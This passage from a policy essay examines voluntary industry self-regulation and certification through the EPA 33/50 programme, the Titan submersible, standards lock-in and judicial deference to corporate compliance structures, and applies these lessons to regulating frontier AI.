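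Both kinds of audit examine a company's management system but set no limit on emissions. A company can pass with an excellent procedure for choosing targets, even if the targets it chooses are easy to meet. The same is true of the information-security and AI management certificates that frontier developers hold.

King and Lenox point to nuclear power as a case where self-regulation had real sanctions behind it. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American operators formed an institute to inspect each other's plants. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have both impartial checks and some outside power, such as a campaign group or the threat of regulation, to discipline members.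 But the nuclear industry was also unusual because it had few companies and regulation limited competition between them, so none could gain much by skimping on safety at the others' expense.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary programme that asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. A company that joined had to file a plan, but faced no penalty for missing its target or dropping out. Of the 10,167 firms that the EPA eventually invited, 1,294 accepted.

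The country met the 50% goal a year early. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that participants' releases fell by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996, while those of non-participants fell by 42.9%. Based on these totals, the programme accounts for at most the difference of about 16 percentage points, and some of that may reflect firms that planned to cut pollution anyway. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. The EPA also measured progress from 1988, so cuts that companies made before they could join counted towards the goal.

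Researchers who tried to isolate the programme's effect disagree.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants whose 197 parent companies had all joined the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to the EPA. Releases fell over time, but whether a plant had made a commitment did not affect how much they fell. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also studied individual plants and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

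Part of the disagreement may come from which plants are compared. If a parent company that joined a voluntary programme made all its plants cut pollution, comparing those plants with each other would hide the effect. A comparison with other companies' plants would reveal it, but would also pick up any other differences between the owners. The magazine Resources (2007) reviewed several voluntary programmes, including 33/50, and found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvements. It advised against relying on such programmes where the goal is a major change in behaviour.

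The EPA had said that joining would not affect enforcement, but Innes and Sam also found that participants in their sample of 319 manufacturers received less scrutiny from regulators after joining. Firms appear to have joined partly because they expected this. They also polluted less, so in this case the regulators seem to have got something in return. But a regulator that inspects volunteers less often will also take longer to notice if they stop trying.

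### The Titan submersible

Averages across thousands of plants are little help in judging a company that rejects all outside checks. OceanGate, an American company, carried paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called Titan. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive.

OceanGate had declined to have Titan classed, a process in which a private body such as DNV or the American Bureau of Shipping reviews a vessel's design, witnesses tests and inspects the vessel during construction and use. OceanGate argued in 2019 that most marine accidents result from operators' mistakes, which classification does little to prevent, and that bringing outsiders up to date on every new idea would slow innovation. The second argument had some basis, because Titan's hull was largely carbon fibre and the established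 rules for passenger submersibles assumed other materials.

Many people in the industry thought this was a reason for more outside review. In 2018 more than three dozen of them signed a letter urging Rush to submit the prototype to DNV. They also objected that OceanGate advertised a design that would meet or exceed DNV's standards but apparently did not intend to follow DNV's process. BetterHelp's HIPAA seal had the same problem, since customers could reasonably assume that somebody had checked the company's compliance.

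The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its August 2025 report that the main causes of the implosion were OceanGate's inadequate processes for designing, certifying, maintaining and inspecting Titan. Passengers had heard a loud bang at the end of a dive in 2022, and data from the hull's sensors changed afterwards, but the company did not investigate properly and kept diving. The board also blamed a workplace where employees feared being fired for raising concerns, and a regulatory framework that did not deal adequately with novel submersibles. It judged the deaths preventable and recommended extending federal requirements to more submersibles.

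In 2018, after OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, he complained to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The board regarded the slow handling of his complaint as a missed chance for the government to intervene.

A single disaster can prove that a danger is real and show what caused it. Investigators recovered the wreckage and sensor data from OceanGate's submersible, which let them trace the failure to the hull and rule out operator error, the company's preferred explanation for marine accidents. This is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation across companies would be.

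But the implosion can't show how much classification reduces risk in general, because the attitude that led Rush to reject classification probably also led him to ignore the sensors. If OceanGate had applied and DNV had refused, Rush might have kept diving, since he was already ignoring advice from most of his industry. An outside reviewer could have told passengers that the hull had failed, but only someone with legal power could have stopped the dives. Titan is therefore better evidence for compulsory checks on dangerous new products than for voluntary ones.

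### Why an inferior rule can last

A rule can outlive its usefulness because each firm that follows it makes it more convenient for the others, an effect economists call increasing returns. Suppose ten robot makers certify their machines to an old standard. The standard is worth $2 million a year to each firm, plus $0.2 million for every other firm that uses it, because users share laboratories, auditors and suppliers. A better standard would be worth $3 million a year, plus the same $0.2 million for each other user. A firm that switched alone would see its annual benefit fall from $3.8 million to $3 million, even though each firm would get $4.8 million if all ten switched.

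| Other firms already using the new standard | Value of keeping the old one ($ million a year) | Value of switching ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

If all ten firms switched together, each would gain $1 million a year, but a firm that switched alone would lose $0.8 million a year, so none switches first. Once three have switched, the rest have a reason to follow.

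Switching costs make this worse. If each firm must spend $4 million on redesign and new certificates, even a coordinated move takes four years to pay for itself, so a firm that plans to replace its robots in three years would oppose it. Suppose the new standard also prevents $5 million a year in injuries that the firms don't pay for. Society would then recover the total cost of $40 million in less than three years, but the firms would still need four.

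The order of events can therefore decide which standard survives, a pattern known as path dependence. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that small early advantages can lead a whole market to settle on the worse of two technologies. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gave the best-known example, describing the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior layout that typists could not abandon. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) replied that the evidence for the rival layout was poor and that some of it came from tests involving its inventor. An old standard may also last because it works, so anyone who calls it locked in has to show that a better one exists.

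Voluntary habits can persist in the same way. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, followed about 12,000 plants until 2013, although the EPA ended the 33/50 programme in 1995. While the programme ran, participants were more likely both to prevent waste at its source, as the EPA preferred, and to recycle, burn or treat it afterwards. The extra prevention did not last once the programme ended, but participants continued to deal with waste after producing it, and shifted towards treatment, the EPA's least preferred method. One plausible reason is that a plant that has paid for treatment equipment can keep using it cheaply, in which case a firm's first response to a temporary rule may outlast the rule.

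### How company practice becomes the law

Courts can also make a practice hard to abandon. The best evidence of legal endogeneity comes from employment discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left much unclear about how to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Personnel managers copied these measures from each other, and lawyers assured their clients that the measures would protect them from lawsuits. Employers' lawyers then presented them in court as signs of fair treatment. Eventually, judges who had seen the measures everywhere began to accept them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, although none of the anti-discrimination statutes explicitly required them.

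In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this account on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned such a structure, treated it as relevant, and deferred to it. Deference meant inferring from the structure that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate. As the structures became more common over the period, judges more often treated them as relevant and more often deferred to them. Judges deferred most when the employee had little clout, and when the case depended on something they could not observe directly, such as the employer's intent.

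Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed the same body of opinions and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The association was especially strong for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Deference would matter less if the structures worked, but Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that many do not. For example, diversity training did little for women and minorities, but agreements that held employers to hiring and promotion goals increased the number who became managers.

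Most disputes settle without a written opinion, so the sample in these studies may not represent ordinary cases. A judge may have examined a grievance procedure carefully without saying so in the opinion, and employers with good procedures may simply have had stronger cases. The data also end in 1999.

The findings are harder still to apply to safety law. Someone hurt by a machine can usually show the injury, and an engineer can test the machine, so a judge has less need to rely on the manufacturer's paperwork. That may be one reason Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a technical standard is almost never conclusive. In a strict liability case like *Sullivan*, the jury may not hear about compliance at all.

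Frontier AI cases may be closer to those in employment law. If a model helps someone commit a crime, a negligence case may depend on whether the developer trained and tested it with reasonable care. Outsiders can't easily judge that, and an injured person has much less power than the developer. A judge might treat a published safety framework, a testing team and an ISO certificate as proof of care without asking what the tests found. This is a prediction from the theory, because no comparable study of AI cases exists yet.

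### Making rules easier to replace

A shared practice shows regulators what is feasible, so it can lead to a better rule if someone checks whether the practice works before making it compulsory. The CFPB did something like this when it studied prepaid card contracts.

Voluntary codes can also change faster than many laws. According to Li and colleagues, the chemical association recognised by 2002 that government regulation had caught up with Responsible Care. The association adopted a security code that year and a new management system in 2003, and approved new codes for product and process safety in 2012. The industry was evidently not locked into its first version, although the weak results for certification show that frequent revision does not guarantee improvement.

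An expiry date can solve the coordination problem in the robot example. If the old standard stops counting on a fixed day, no firm has to switch first. An expiry date also shifts the burden of argument from those who want to remove the rule to those who want to keep it. But a useful protection can lapse because a legislature is too busy to renew it. Companies may also avoid long-term investment if they know a rule is temporary. McGuire and colleagues raise this possibility for 33/50, in which participants had only a few years to show results.

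Exemptions let a regulator try an alternative on a small scale while the old rule still applies to everyone else. The FAA had approved thousands of commercial drone flights by exemption before it let drone operators take a written test instead of holding a licence to fly crewed aircraft. But this works only if the regulator collects data from the exempt firms and acts on what it learns. Otherwise firms can keep renewing their exemptions while the old rule stays in place.

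A performance-based standard sets a result and leaves the method to the manufacturer, so new technology is less likely to make it obsolete. NHTSA's proposed brake standard would do this for driverless cars. The 33/50 programme shows a weakness of this approach, because the EPA counted every kind of reduction equally and firms tended to use the method the EPA liked least. A regulator that cares how firms reach a result has to include that in the standard.

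Performance standards also require something to measure. Engineers can measure a car's stopping distance in an afternoon, and they can test a submersible's hull by repeatedly sending the vessel below its working depth with nobody inside. They have no equally good way to measure whether a frontier model will behave safely in situations that nobody has tested. For some time, rules for these models will therefore probably have to specify procedures rather than results. Procedures go out of date more easily, so these rules need expiry dates more than performance standards do.
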